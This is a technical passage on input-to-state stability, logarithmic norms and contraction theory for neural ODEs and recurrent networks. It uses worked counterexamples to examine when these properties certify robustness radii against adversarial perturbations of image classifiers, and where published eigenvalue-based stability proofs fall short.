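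## What input-to-state stability bounds and what it leaves open

In all of these counterexamples, the image only sets the initial state. When the image $u$ instead enters the vector field, $\dot z = f(z,u)$, input-to-state stability (ISS) accounts for it by adding an input term, $\gamma(\|u\|_\infty)$, to the fading term $\beta(\|z(0)\|, t)$ in the bound on $\|z(t)\|$. This bound is hard to use for robustness claims because $\|u\|_\infty$ measures the whole image, while an attacker changes only a small part of it.

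### Lyapunov functions and gains

Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, wanted a definition of "bounded inputs give bounded outputs" that fitted Lyapunov theory, and engineers still prove ISS with Lyapunov functions. An ISS Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state a kind of energy that lies between two increasing functions of its distance to the origin, $\psi_1(\|z\|) \le V(z) \le \psi_2(\|z\|)$, both of class $\mathcal K_\infty$. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Stable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, use the condition

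$$\dot V \le -\alpha(z) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|z\| \ge g(\|u\|),$$

where $\alpha$ is positive away from the origin and $g$ is of class $\mathcal K$. The energy has to fall only when the state is large compared with the input.

If the input never exceeds size $r$, the energy falls until the trajectory reaches the ball of radius $g(r)$, and the speed of the fall determines $\beta$. Inside the ball the energy may rise again, but never above $\psi_2(g(r))$, the most it can be anywhere in the ball. A state with that much energy is at most $\psi_1^{-1}(\psi_2(g(r)))$ from the origin, and this distance is the gain $\gamma(r)$. If $V = z^\top P z$, the gain is $g(r)$ times the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$.

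Sontag and Yuan Wang proved the converse in 1995: if $f$ is Lipschitz on bounded sets and $f(0,0)=0$, every ISS system has a smooth ISS Lyapunov function (reported in Mironchenko, 2024, *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*). However, there is no general method for finding one for nonlinear systems.

An ISS system can still respond very strongly to a modest input. For a linear system $\dot z = Az + Bu$, Sontag gives an explicit gain, $\|B\|\int_0^\infty \|e^{sA}\|\,ds$ times the input size. If $A$ is the matrix from the previous section, with eigenvalues $-1$ and a corner entry of 100, and $B$ is the identity, the factor is between 100 and 101. The constant input $(0,1)$ then brings the state to rest at $(100,1)$.

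### ISS without incremental ISS

Consider a classifier with a two-pixel image $(u_1,u_2)$ and a single number $x$ as its state:

$$\dot x = -x^3 + u_1 x + u_2, \qquad x(0)=0.$$

Its label is the sign of $x(T)$. To prove that the equation is ISS, take $V = x^2/2$, which gives

$$\dot V = -x^4 + u_1x^2 + u_2x.$$

If $|x| > (2|u_1|)^{1/2}$, the second term is smaller than $x^4/2$. If $|x| > (2|u_2|)^{1/3}$, so is the third. Once $|x|$ exceeds both thresholds, $x^2$ therefore decreases. Replacing each 2 by a 4 leaves some decay to spare, $\dot V \le -x^4/2$, and integrating this gives a complete ISS estimate from any initial state:

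$$|x(t)| \le \frac{|x(0)|}{\sqrt{1+x(0)^2\,t}} + \max\left\{(4\|u_1\|_\infty)^{1/2},\ (4\|u_2\|_\infty)^{1/3}\right\}.$$

The images $(1, 0.001)$ and $(1, -0.001)$ differ by 0.002 in one pixel. Near zero the first trajectory follows $\dot x \approx x + 0.001$, so it grows like $0.001(e^t-1)$. It reaches 0.0017 at $t=1$, 0.15 at $t=5$ and 0.74 at $t=7$, and by $T=10$ it has levelled off at 0.9995. Changing the signs of both $x$ and $u_2$ leaves the equation unchanged, so the second trajectory mirrors the first and ends at $-0.9995$. The outputs are a thousand times as far apart as the images, and the labels differ.

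Neither trajectory violates the ISS estimate. With $u_1 = 1$ and such a small $u_2$, the sharper thresholds keep a trajectory that starts at zero within $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ of the origin, and points within that distance can receive either label. By the triangle inequality, the best bound ISS gives on the gap between the two trajectories is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, and shrinking the second pixel to a billionth would not improve it.

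Incremental ISS would require the gap to be at most $\gamma(0.002)$, because both trajectories start at the same state. For images $(1,\delta)$ and $(1,-\delta)$, the outputs settle slightly more than 2 apart however small $\delta > 0$ is. So $\gamma(2\delta)$ would have to be at least 2 for every positive $\delta$, which is impossible for a continuous function with $\gamma(0)=0$.

A second proof uses the Lyapunov functions for pairs of states from *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties* (Angeli, 2002). Such a function is zero when the two states are equal and positive otherwise, and it must decrease when different states receive the same input. If both trajectories receive the image $(1,0)$, the equation becomes the bistable $\dot x = x - x^3$. Trajectories that start at $1$ and $-1$ then stay there, so no function of the pair can decrease.

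The first pixel causes the trouble because it multiplies the state. Without it, the equation is $\dot x = -x^3 + u_2$, and the distance $e$ between two trajectories satisfies $\dot e \le -e^3/4 + |\Delta u_2|$, where $\Delta u_2$ is the difference between the inputs. This system is incrementally ISS, with gain $(4r)^{1/3}$. For small perturbations, however, the gain's shape near zero matters as much as its existence, and a cube root is very steep there. The constant inputs $\pm 0.001$ eventually lead to the states $\pm 0.1$, so an input difference of 0.002 becomes a state difference of 0.2. This hundredfold magnification is exactly what the gain allows.

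### When ISS protects a label

Piengeon and Guiver (2024), in *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability*, say ISS is useful in practice because it guarantees that small noise or disturbances have a correspondingly small effect on the state. This guarantee holds when the noise is the whole input. A classifier's input is an image plus noise, so one must shift the origin before the guarantee applies.

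Mironchenko describes this as a common approach in control: engineers design for an ideal trajectory and treat the difference between the real and ideal trajectories as the disturbance. For a classifier, fix one clean image $u$ and an equilibrium $z^*$ of its differential equation, so that $f(z^*,u)=0$. Let $e = z - z^*$ be the deviation and $\epsilon$ the attacker's change to the image. Then

$$\dot e = f(z^*+e,\ u+\epsilon),$$

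which is at rest when $e$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero. If this shifted system is ISS,

$$\|z(T)-z^*\| \le \beta(\|z(0)-z^*\|,\,T) + \gamma(\|\epsilon\|).$$

Suppose $z^*$ lies in the correct label's region, at distance $d$ from the nearest boundary. The predicted label is correct whenever the right-hand side of the input-to-state stability bound is less than $d$. LyaNet's robustness theorem also treats the image perturbation as a disturbance.

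The two-pixel classifier shows what one has to know to use this argument. Take the image $(1, 0.5)$ and let the attacker change only the second pixel. The equation has one equilibrium, $x^* \approx 1.19$, and the deviation obeys

$$\dot e = -(x^2 + x x^* + x^{*2} - 1)\,e + \epsilon.$$

For $x \ge 0$ the bracket is at least $x^{*2}-1 \approx 0.42$, so

$$|e(T)| \le e^{-0.42T}\,|e(0)| + (1-e^{-0.42T})\,\frac{|\epsilon|}{0.42}.$$

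The gain is about 2.4 times the size of the perturbation. The margin, which is the distance from $x^*$ to the boundary at zero, is 1.19. The initial deviation is also 1.19, since the state starts at zero. The right-hand side is therefore below the margin exactly when $|\epsilon| < 0.5$, for any positive $T$. The trajectory must also stay in the region $x \ge 0$, where the estimate holds, and it does because the velocity at zero is $0.5+\epsilon > 0$. The certified radius of 0.5 is the true radius, because the state stays at zero when $\epsilon = -0.5$ and the label flips when $\epsilon < -0.5$.

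The certified radius depends heavily on which states the estimate must cover. If the estimate must hold for every real $x$, the bracket can fall to 0.065, the gain rises to about 15, and the radius shrinks to 0.077. No proof that covers every initial state could certify a radius above 0.115, because a perturbation of that size creates a second equilibrium at $-0.58$, on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier never reaches this equilibrium from $x(0)=0$, but a global estimate must also cover trajectories that start there.

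*Regional Input-to-State Stability for Systems on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) includes these restrictions in the definition. The definition requires a set of initial states and a largest admissible input such that every resulting trajectory stays in a prescribed domain and satisfies the bound with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In the example, the initial states are those with $x \ge 0$, and the perturbation must stay below 0.5.

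The gain also changes from image to image. For $(1, 0.001)$, the same calculation on $x \ge 0$ gives a gain of about 1,000 and a certified radius of 0.001, which is again correct. An ISS proof for one clean image therefore doesn't cover the next, so a defence that relies on ISS needs a gain and a margin for each image it certifies. Incremental ISS needs no separate gains, because it amounts to ISS around every trajectory with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

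### Separate conditions for recurrent networks

Researchers who use recurrent networks to model and control machines have long distinguished between the two properties. A recurrent network updates its state in discrete steps and receives a new input at each step, so its input is a signal over time and a disturbance can vary between steps.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, give one condition for each property. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a recurrent network that computes a candidate state and uses gates to decide how much of the old state to keep. Write $U_r$, $U_f$ and $U_z$ for the weights through which the old state affects the candidate, the forget gate and the update gate. The norms below are largest absolute row sums, and $\bar\sigma_f$, $\bar\sigma_z$ and $\bar\phi_r$ are upper bounds on the outputs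 of the two gates and the candidate. The network is ISS if

$$\|U_r\|\,\bar\sigma_f < 1,$$

and incrementally ISS, for initial states with entries between $-1$ and 1, if

$$\|U_r\|\left(\tfrac14\|U_f\| + \bar\sigma_f\right) < 1 - \tfrac14\,\frac{1+\bar\phi_r}{1-\bar\sigma_z}\,\|U_z\|.$$

The general incremental condition provably implies the ISS condition, but the converse is false. The ISS condition does not involve the update gate's weights, so it can hold however large they are. The incremental condition cannot hold once $\|U_z\|$ exceeds about 1.04, because $\bar\sigma_z$ increases with those weights. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails the incremental condition may still be incrementally ISS. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls such conditions conservative because they rely on worst-case norm bounds.

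*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that three papers between 2019 and 2021 established asymptotic stability, ISS and incremental ISS for single-layer long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another gated design. It uses the incremental property to bound the recovery time, which is how long an LSTM's output takes to return to normal after a burst of bad inputs. Once the burst ends, the trajectories with and without it receive the same inputs and differ only in their current states, and $\beta$ limits how long that difference lasts. Ordinary ISS cannot give this bound because it does not force two trajectories under the same non-zero input to converge.

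D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, prove the incremental property for a broad class of recurrent networks. They use a Lyapunov function of the kind Angeli proposed, in this case a weighted squared distance between two states. This function decreases at each step except for a term that depends on the difference between the two inputs.

Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* that global incremental ISS may not be achievable for a given network. Raising the adjustable parameters in their design conditions makes the conditions easier to satisfy but shrinks the region where the guarantee holds.

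Yang and colleagues built ISS into a neural ODE, which they used to model electronic circuits rather than to classify images. Their vector field is a linear decay term plus one hidden layer, and they scale down one weight matrix whenever the stability condition would otherwise fail. The condition also gives every constant input a single equilibrium that attracts all trajectories, which ISS alone does not guarantee. Trajectories under the image $(1,0)$ therefore cannot split between $+1$ and $-1$. A robustness certificate would also need a bound on how far the equilibrium moves when the input changes, which their theorems do not provide.

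## Theorems that bound the difference between two outputs

Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in his 1958 thesis to bound the errors of approximate solutions to differential equations (Söderlind, 2006, *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*). It gives a bound on the difference between two trajectories, which is relevant to robustness because an attacker's perturbation, like a numerical error, moves the state onto a neighbouring trajectory.

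### The exponential bound

Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be two trajectories of $\dot z = f(z)$, and let $e = \tilde z - z$. Integrating the Jacobian $J$ along the straight line from $z$ to $\tilde z$ gives $f(\tilde z) - f(z) = \int_0^1 J(z+se)\,e\,ds$. The squared distance therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = 2\int_0^1 e^\top J(z+se)\,e\,ds.$$

Only the symmetric part of $J$ contributes to $e^\top J e$, since the antisymmetric part turns $e$ without changing its length. The integrand is at most $\mu_2(J)\|e\|^2$, where $\mu_2(J)$, the logarithmic norm for the 2-norm, is the largest eigenvalue of $(J+J^\top)/2$. Suppose $\mu_2(J) \le \mu$ at every state on the line between the two trajectories, at every time up to $T$. Then

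$$\|\tilde z(T) - z(T)\| \le e^{\mu T}\,\|\tilde z(0) - z(0)\|.$$

In practice, one checks the condition on a convex set that contains all the trajectories, because such a set also contains the line segments between them. If the best available $\mu$ changes over time, its integral replaces $\mu T$, so contraction late in the interval can offset expansion early in it.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ gives the same inequality with $L$ in place of $\mu$, but $L$ can't be negative. For $f(z) = -5z$, $L$ is 5 and $\mu$ is $-5$. At $T=1$, the Lipschitz bound is a factor of 148, while the logarithmic norm gives the true factor, 0.007.

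The same argument works in any norm. Over a short time $h$ the difference $e$ becomes roughly $(I+hJ)e$, so its growth rate is at most

$$\mu(J) = \lim_{h\to 0^+} \frac{\|I+hJ\|-1}{h}.$$

For the infinity-norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry in absolute value, this works out as

$$\mu_\infty(J) = \max_i \Big( J_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} |J_{ij}| \Big).$$

The logarithmic norm $\mu_\infty(J)$ of the Jacobian $J$ is negative exactly when every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If $\mu_\infty(J)\le\mu$ at every state and time, the largest change to any component of the final state, at time $T$, is at most $e^{\mu T}$ times the largest change to any component of the initial state.

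No weaker condition guarantees the same conclusion. For a constant matrix $A$, *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (Higham, 2022) proves that $\mu(A)$ is the smallest $\theta$ for which $\|e^{At}\| \le e^{\theta t}$ at all times. For nonlinear systems, *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2021) states that $\mu(J) \le -c$ at every state if and only if every two trajectories approach each other at rate $c$ from the start, in the same norm.

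When the image $x$ enters the vector field $f(z,x)$, the derivation picks up one more term. Let $\ell$ bound the norm of the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$. The distance then grows at a rate of at most $\mu\|e\| + \ell\|\epsilon\|$, and if both trajectories start at the same state,

$$\|\tilde z(T)-z(T)\| \le \ell\,\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu}\,\|\epsilon\|,$$

or $\ell T\|\epsilon\|$ when $\mu=0$. For negative $\mu$ this is incremental ISS with an explicit gain, $\ell/|\mu|$. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, establish incremental ISS for contracting systems in norms other than the Euclidean one, including the infinity-norm.

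### Computing μ for a network

*Contractivity of Neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) studies the vector field $\sigma(Az+b)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each component separately. Its Jacobian is $DA$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$. These slopes depend on the state, so a bound for all inputs needs the largest $\mu_2(DA)$ over every diagonal $D$ with entries between the smallest slope $m$ and 1.

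Looking at $A$ alone can mislead. One of their examples is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $\mu_2(A) \approx -0.92$. They calculate that contraction in the 2-norm is only guaranteed if no slope falls below 0.202. Many networks use a leaky ReLU, an activation function with slope 1 for positive arguments and a small slope, here 0.1, for negative ones. The worst case is then $D = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, where $\mu_2(DA)$ is 0.15.

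In the infinity-norm, however, the same network contracts. Each slope multiplies a whole row of $A$, so it can't change the sign of that row's entry in the formula for $\mu_\infty$. This entry is $-1$ for both rows of $A$, so $\mu_\infty(DA) \le -0.1$ for every admissible $D$.

For the 2-norm, finding the worst $D$ is hard in high dimensions. The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of $D$, so some combination of extreme slopes attains the maximum, but a layer of 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ such combinations. Guglielmi and colleagues use a gradient search instead, which may stop at a local maximum below the global one. For one 3 by 3 matrix with $m = 0.2$, they report three local maxima, at about 0.82, 0.88 and 1.14. A search that stopped at the first would give a growth factor of 2.3 at $T=1$, but the correct bound is 3.1. A gradient search therefore gives a lower bound on $\mu$, while a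 certificate needs an upper bound.

### From output difference to certified radius

Now take the typical classifier, with feature extractor $h$, flow, and linear output layer $V$ with columns $v_l$. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$, a perturbation $\epsilon$ of the image moves the initial state by at most $L_h\|\epsilon\|$ and the final state by at most $e^{\mu T}L_h\|\epsilon\|$. The margin of the predicted class $y$ over class $l$, written $s_y - s_l$, shrinks by at most $\|v_y - v_l\|$ times that. The label is therefore safe whenever

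$$\|\epsilon\| < \min_{l\neq y}\ \frac{s_y - s_l}{\|v_y - v_l\|\; L_h\; e^{\mu T}}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Only the factor $e^{\mu T}$ is specific to neural ODEs. *LiST* (2026) credits the general version, for any classifier with a known Lipschitz constant, to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes similar certificates with a separate Lipschitz constant for each competing class's margin. In the formula here, that constant is the denominator.

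For example, the output layer of Kang and colleagues has $\|v_y - v_l\| \approx 1.49$. Suppose the smallest margin is 3, $L_h = 2$ and $T = 1$.

| What is known about the flow | Growth factor | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 5 | 148 | 0.007 |
| $\mu = 1$ | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| $\mu = 0$ | 1 | 1.01 |
| $\mu = -1$ | 0.37 | 2.74 |

These radii are Euclidean, so changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.013 uses up a radius of 0.37. If the attacker is limited by the largest change to any pixel, one can use $\mu_\infty$, measure $L_h$ in the infinity-norm and replace $\|v_y - v_l\|$ with the 1-norm $\|v_y - v_l\|_1$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the general version from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each norm with its dual.

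The second row of the table shows why contraction is sufficient but not necessary. With $\mu=1$ the flow may expand differences everywhere, yet the certificate is still more than fifty times larger than the one from the Lipschitz constant. The bistable equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ has $\mu = 1$ because its Jacobian reaches its maximum of 1 at the decision boundary. Although the equation has two attractors, its sensitivity is at most 2.72 at $T=1$ and reaches 148 only at $T=5$. Guglielmi and colleagues also point out that the worst-case logarithmic norm can reach a moderate $\alpha > 0$ while growth is still limited to $e^{\alpha T}$. The product $\mu T$ has to be small enough for the margins the network achieves.

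*LiST* notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so $L_h$ is usually an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. A deep feature extractor can make this product so large that no plausible $\mu$ can compensate for it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) observes that nearly every feed-forward network is Lipschitz, so the theorem alone is of little use. A useful method also needs a known constant and certificates large enough to matter.

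The formula also assumes that the computer solves the differential equation exactly. An Euler step of size $h$ replaces $z$ by $z + hf(z)$ and multiplies the difference between two states by at most $\sqrt{1+2h\mu+h^2L^2}$. With $\mu=-1$ and $L=5$, this factor is below 1 only for $h<0.08$. For ten steps of size 0.1, the bound is 1.28 instead of the 0.37 in the table. Guglielmi and colleagues also require a small enough step when they carry contraction over to the discretised network.

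### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian cannot replace the logarithmic norm, for two reasons. First, a difference can grow before it decays even when all the eigenvalues are negative, as it does by a factor of 37 for the earlier matrix with the corner entry of 100. Second, the Jacobian changes along a trajectory. A small difference $\delta$ follows the linear equation $\dot\delta = J(z(t))\,\delta$, and the eigenvalues of a time-varying matrix do not determine whether $\delta$ eventually decays.

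The standard counterexample comes from Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*:

$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1+\tfrac32\cos^2 t & 1-\tfrac32\cos t\sin t \\ -1-\tfrac32\sin t\cos t & -1+\tfrac32\sin^2 t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A(t)$ are $-\frac14 \pm \frac{\sqrt7}{4}i$ at every time $t$, so both always have negative real part. Yet substitution shows that $e^{t/2}(-\cos t, \sin t)$ solves $\dot\delta = A(t)\delta$, and the norm of this solution grows by a factor of about 148 between $t=0$ and $t=10$.

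Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain that this solution grows because it rotates with $A(t)$ and so always points in the direction of growth. If $A(t)$ stopped changing, the state would move outwards for a while, then turn into a direction where it moves inwards. The symmetric part of $A(t)$ always has eigenvalues $1/2$ and $-1$, so the logarithmic norm is $1/2$. The solution lies along the eigenvector for $1/2$, so the bound $e^{t/2}$ is exact.

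Guglielmi and colleagues cite a textbook counterexample to the same inference. Linearising their neural ODE along a trajectory gives $\dot v = D(t)A\,v$, and they argue that eigenvalues with negative real parts, for every $D(t)$, would not guarantee even asymptotic stability. They therefore require the logarithmic norm to be non-positive for all admissible slopes. Their Jacobian has a special form, a fixed $A$ with changing slopes, which the Markus–Yamabe matrix does not share. But the special form doesn't remove the problem. Take

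$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and slopes between 0.1 and 1. Every $DA$ has eigenvalues with negative real parts. Use $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$ while $v$ turns from the vertical axis to the horizontal one, then $D = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$ until it is vertical again, and repeat. Each quarter-turn takes about 5.5 units of time and makes $v$ about 2.3 times longer. In a real network the trajectory determines the slopes, and it may never produce this sequence. Guglielmi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own bound, which is sharp only if some trajectory realises the worst slopes.

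The argument also survives when the vector field does not depend on time. Markus and Yamabe discussed the conjecture that a system whose Jacobian has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, at every state, must converge to its equilibrium. Castañeda and Robledo (2018), in *A Spectral Dichotomy Version of the Nonautonomous Markus–Yamabe Conjecture*, report that it is true in one and two dimensions and false from three upwards, citing a polynomial counterexample from 1997. One such system is

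$$\dot x = -x + z(x+yz)^2, \qquad \dot y = -y - (x+yz)^2, \qquad \dot z = -z.$$

All three eigenvalues of its Jacobian are $-1$ at every state, but one solution, $(18e^t,\,-12e^{2t},\,e^{-t})$, goes to infinity. The hidden states of neural ODEs usually have dozens of dimensions, so the two-dimensional theorem rarely applies.

A positive logarithmic norm also does not prove that a flow is fragile. Josić and Rosenbaum describe a rotating symmetric matrix, due to Wu, whose eigenvalues are always $-13$ and $2$ but whose solutions all decay. Its logarithmic norm is 2, which bounds the difference between two solutions at $t=1$ by 7.4 times its initial size, but the actual difference is at most about 0.61 times its initial size.

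### The choice of norm

The logarithmic norm depends on how one measures distance, and a poor choice can hide contraction. A symmetric positive definite matrix $P$ defines the weighted norm $\|z\|_P = \sqrt{z^\top P z}$, and the derivation of the exponential bound goes through in it. The condition becomes

$$P J + J^\top P \preceq 2\mu P.$$

With $\mu < 0$ this is essentially Boris Demidovich's condition. As Rüffer and colleagues state it, a system is incrementally stable if a constant matrix $P$ makes the symmetric matrix $\frac12(PJ+J^\top P)$ negative definite, uniformly over all states and times.

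As with any metric, converting back to Euclidean distance multiplies the bound by a constant, here $K = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(P)/\lambda_{\min}(P)}$.

For the matrix with corner entry 100, rescaling the second coordinate by a factor $w$ divides that entry by $w$. The logarithmic norm falls from 49 to $-1 + 50/w$, and $K$ is $w$. The earlier choice, $w=100$, gives contraction at rate 0.5 and a Euclidean bound of 61 at $T=1$. The smallest bound at $T=1$ is 50, which occurs at $w=50$, where the contraction rate is zero. For a classifier, one should therefore choose the metric that minimises $Ke^{\mu T}$ at the time $T$ when the classifier reads its output, rather than the metric with the fastest contraction.

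A certificate can avoid the full factor $K$ by measuring the feature extractor's output in the weighted norm and the columns of $V$ in its dual, and converting only at the two ends of the network. If the output layer uses only the second coordinate of this system, the weight cancels and the sensitivity to the initial state is $e^{-T}$, so the 37-fold growth does not affect the scores.

Forni and Sepulchre go further and let the measure of length vary from state to state, so one framework covers both weighted Euclidean norms and others such as the infinity-norm. Angeli's Lyapunov functions for pairs of states are another way to prove pairwise decay. *Incremental versus Differential Approaches to Exponential Stability and Passivity* (2024) shows that one can construct either kind of proof from the other.

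The 1-norm and infinity-norm have a practical advantage: their formulas need only additions. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, put the cost of certifying a Lipschitz constant in these norms at the order of $d^2$ operations for matrices of size $d$, against $d^3$ for eigenvalue methods in the 2-norm. They also characterise every suitable vector field. A Lipschitz $f$ never increases distances in the 1-norm or infinity-norm if and only if

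$$f(z) = -\gamma z + \phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{Lip}(\phi) \le \gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$ in the same norm.

One direction holds because the decay term lowers the logarithmic norm by $\gamma$ and $\phi$ raises it by at most its Lipschitz constant. For the other direction, we can choose $\gamma$ large enough that $J+\gamma I$ has no negative diagonal entries. The formulas for the norm and the logarithmic norm differ only in whether they take the absolute value of the diagonal, so the two are equal for this matrix, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$ can't exceed $\gamma$. An engineer can therefore train any network $\phi$ with a known Lipschitz constant and add enough decay, without a penalty term or a projection step. The Euclidean version of the theorem is false because a pure rotation preserves Euclidean distances, but adding $\gamma I$ to its Jacobian always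 gives a matrix of norm greater than $\gamma$.

These norms are also poorly suited to rotation. Kuang and Lin prove that a diagonalisable 2 by 2 matrix contracts in some weighted 1-norm or infinity-norm if and only if each eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $|\operatorname{Im}\lambda| < -\operatorname{Re}\lambda$. A linear system with eigenvalues $-1\pm2i$, a damped oscillation, fails this test, although it contracts in a weighted Euclidean norm. Kuang and Lin's experiments fit a flow in the plane and a network of four interacting opinions, so they do not show whether image classifiers need such oscillations.

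### One limit point for every class

When the image sets the initial state, a time-invariant flow that contracts everywhere draws all classes towards one equilibrium, so the classifier has to separate them at a finite $T$, by margins that shrink as $T$ grows. Take an image $x_a$ of class $y$ and an image $x_b$ of class $l$, and a flow with $\mu = -\lambda$. Adding the margin of $y$ over $l$ at $x_a$ to the margin of $l$ over $y$ at $x_b$ gives $(v_y-v_l)^\top(z_a(T)-z_b(T))$, so the two margins together are at most

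$$\|v_y - v_l\|\;L_h\;e^{-\lambda T}\,\|x_a - x_b\|.$$

In the example above, two margins of 3 require final states at least 4.0 apart. With 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 and $L_h=2$, the initial states can be at most 56 apart, so the two margins cannot both be 3 once $\lambda T$ exceeds about 2.6. The radius of 2.74 in the last row of the table is possible only if the two images are at least 5.5 apart.

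Dividing the sum of the margins by the denominator of the certified radius removes $\lambda$ and $T$, so the certified radii of the two images can't add up to more than $\|x_a - x_b\|$. Faster contraction doesn't raise this limit, because it shrinks the margins as well as the perturbations. It helps only if the flow shrinks the differences that separate the classes less than other differences. The logarithmic norm measures the slowest-shrinking direction, so the certificate is tightest when that is the direction between the classes. Forni and Sepulchre define a weaker property, horizontal contraction, which requires decay only in chosen directions. These could in principle exclude the direction between the classes, but then perturbations along that direction have no bound from this property.

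Enlarging the output weights restores the margins but not the radius, since $\|v_y-v_l\|$ grows in proportion. Consistent with this, De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* that a neural ODE between two linear layers can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded set if only the Lipschitz constant of the flow map is restricted, or only the norms of the linear layers' weights. Restricting both reduces expressiveness. Unrestricted linear layers can undo the flow's shrinking, so a contracting flow alone does not limit the sensitivity of the whole network.

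If the image enters the vector field instead, the images need not share an equilibrium, and the margins can settle at positive values as $T$ grows. A perturbation of the image changes the final state by less than $\ell/\lambda$ times the perturbation's size, however long the equation runs, where $\ell$ is the vector field's sensitivity to the image and $\lambda$ is the contraction rate. A certificate for this design divides the margin by $\|v_y-v_l\|\,\ell/\lambda$, and training has to keep $\ell$ small compared with $\lambda$.

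## Published proofs that argue from a stable equilibrium

The certificates in the previous section need a bound on the logarithmic norm, or another pairwise condition, wherever an attacker can push the state. Several well-known papers on stable neural ODEs establish neither. They prove a fact about an equilibrium, the Jacobian's eigenvalues or a single trajectory, and then conclude that a perturbed input ends up close to the clean one. The conclusion may hold for some of the trained networks, but the proofs do not establish it. In most cases, one can identify the extra condition they would need.

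### The eigenvalue test

An early example is *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Haber and Ruthotto try to make very deep residual networks trainable. They treat the network as Euler steps for $\dot y = \sigma(K(t)^\top y + b(t))$, where $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. They require the forward pass to be well-posed, meaning that its output depends continuously on its input. Every Lipschitz vector field has a continuous flow map, so this requirement, taken literally, is very weak. But they worry that noise "may be drastically amplified", so they evidently mean something stronger.

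In *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks*, Chang, Meng, Haber, Ruthotto and colleagues (2017) call a system stable if a small change in the input leads to a small change in the final result. They write the change as $\|\delta Y(t)\| \approx e^{\lambda t}\|\delta Y(0)\|$ and require $\lambda \le 0$. This definition is pairwise, and they name adversarial attacks as one reason to want this kind of stability.

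Both papers call the equation stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a non-positive real part at all times, and Chang and colleagues describe this as a sufficient condition. It is not sufficient for stability as they define it, because differences between solutions can grow before they decay and the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. A revised version of Haber and Ruthotto's paper adds that $K(t)$ should change slowly, with a caveat about kinematic eigenvalues, which account for the Jacobian's change over time. Slowly changing weights are not enough either, because the Jacobian is $D K^\top$, where $D$ holds the slopes of $\sigma$, and $D$ changes as the state moves even if $K$ is constant.

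One of the architectures that Chang and colleagues propose passes the test and still amplifies. They split the state into two halves and let each drive the other:

$$\dot y = K_1^\top\sigma(K_1 z + b_1), \qquad \dot z = -K_2^\top\sigma(K_2 y + b_2).$$

They prove that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian are imaginary for any weights. Let $y$ and $z$ be single numbers, with $K_1 = 10$, $K_2 = 0.1$, no biases and $\sigma = \tanh$. Near zero, where $\tanh$ has slope 1, the equations become $\dot y = 100z$ and $\dot z = -0.01y$. The eigenvalues are $\pm i$, but the state moves around a very elongated ellipse. A small offset in $z$ becomes an offset in $y$ that is 84 times as large at $t=1$ and 100 times as large at $t=\pi/2$.

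Haber and Ruthotto also simplify the test. Since the slopes of $\sigma$ are never negative, they argue, it is enough for the eigenvalues of $K$ itself to have negative real parts. That step fails too. For

$$K^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

the eigenvalues are $-1\pm2i$. If the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about $0.35 \pm 0.61i$, so the system fails the original test.

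Their recommended design avoids this error by making the weight matrix antisymmetric, which keeps the Jacobian's eigenvalues imaginary whatever the activation's slopes. They illustrate the design with a rotation matrix and say that it preserves the distances between features. This is true for a linear activation and nearly true for $\tanh$ close to the origin. Further from the origin, the slopes differ between neurons, the logarithmic norm becomes positive, and neighbouring trajectories can separate.

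Both papers are mainly about trainability. Haber and Ruthotto warn against strong contraction because it removes differences that the classifier needs. The papers' stability argument becomes a problem when someone uses it to defend against attacks.

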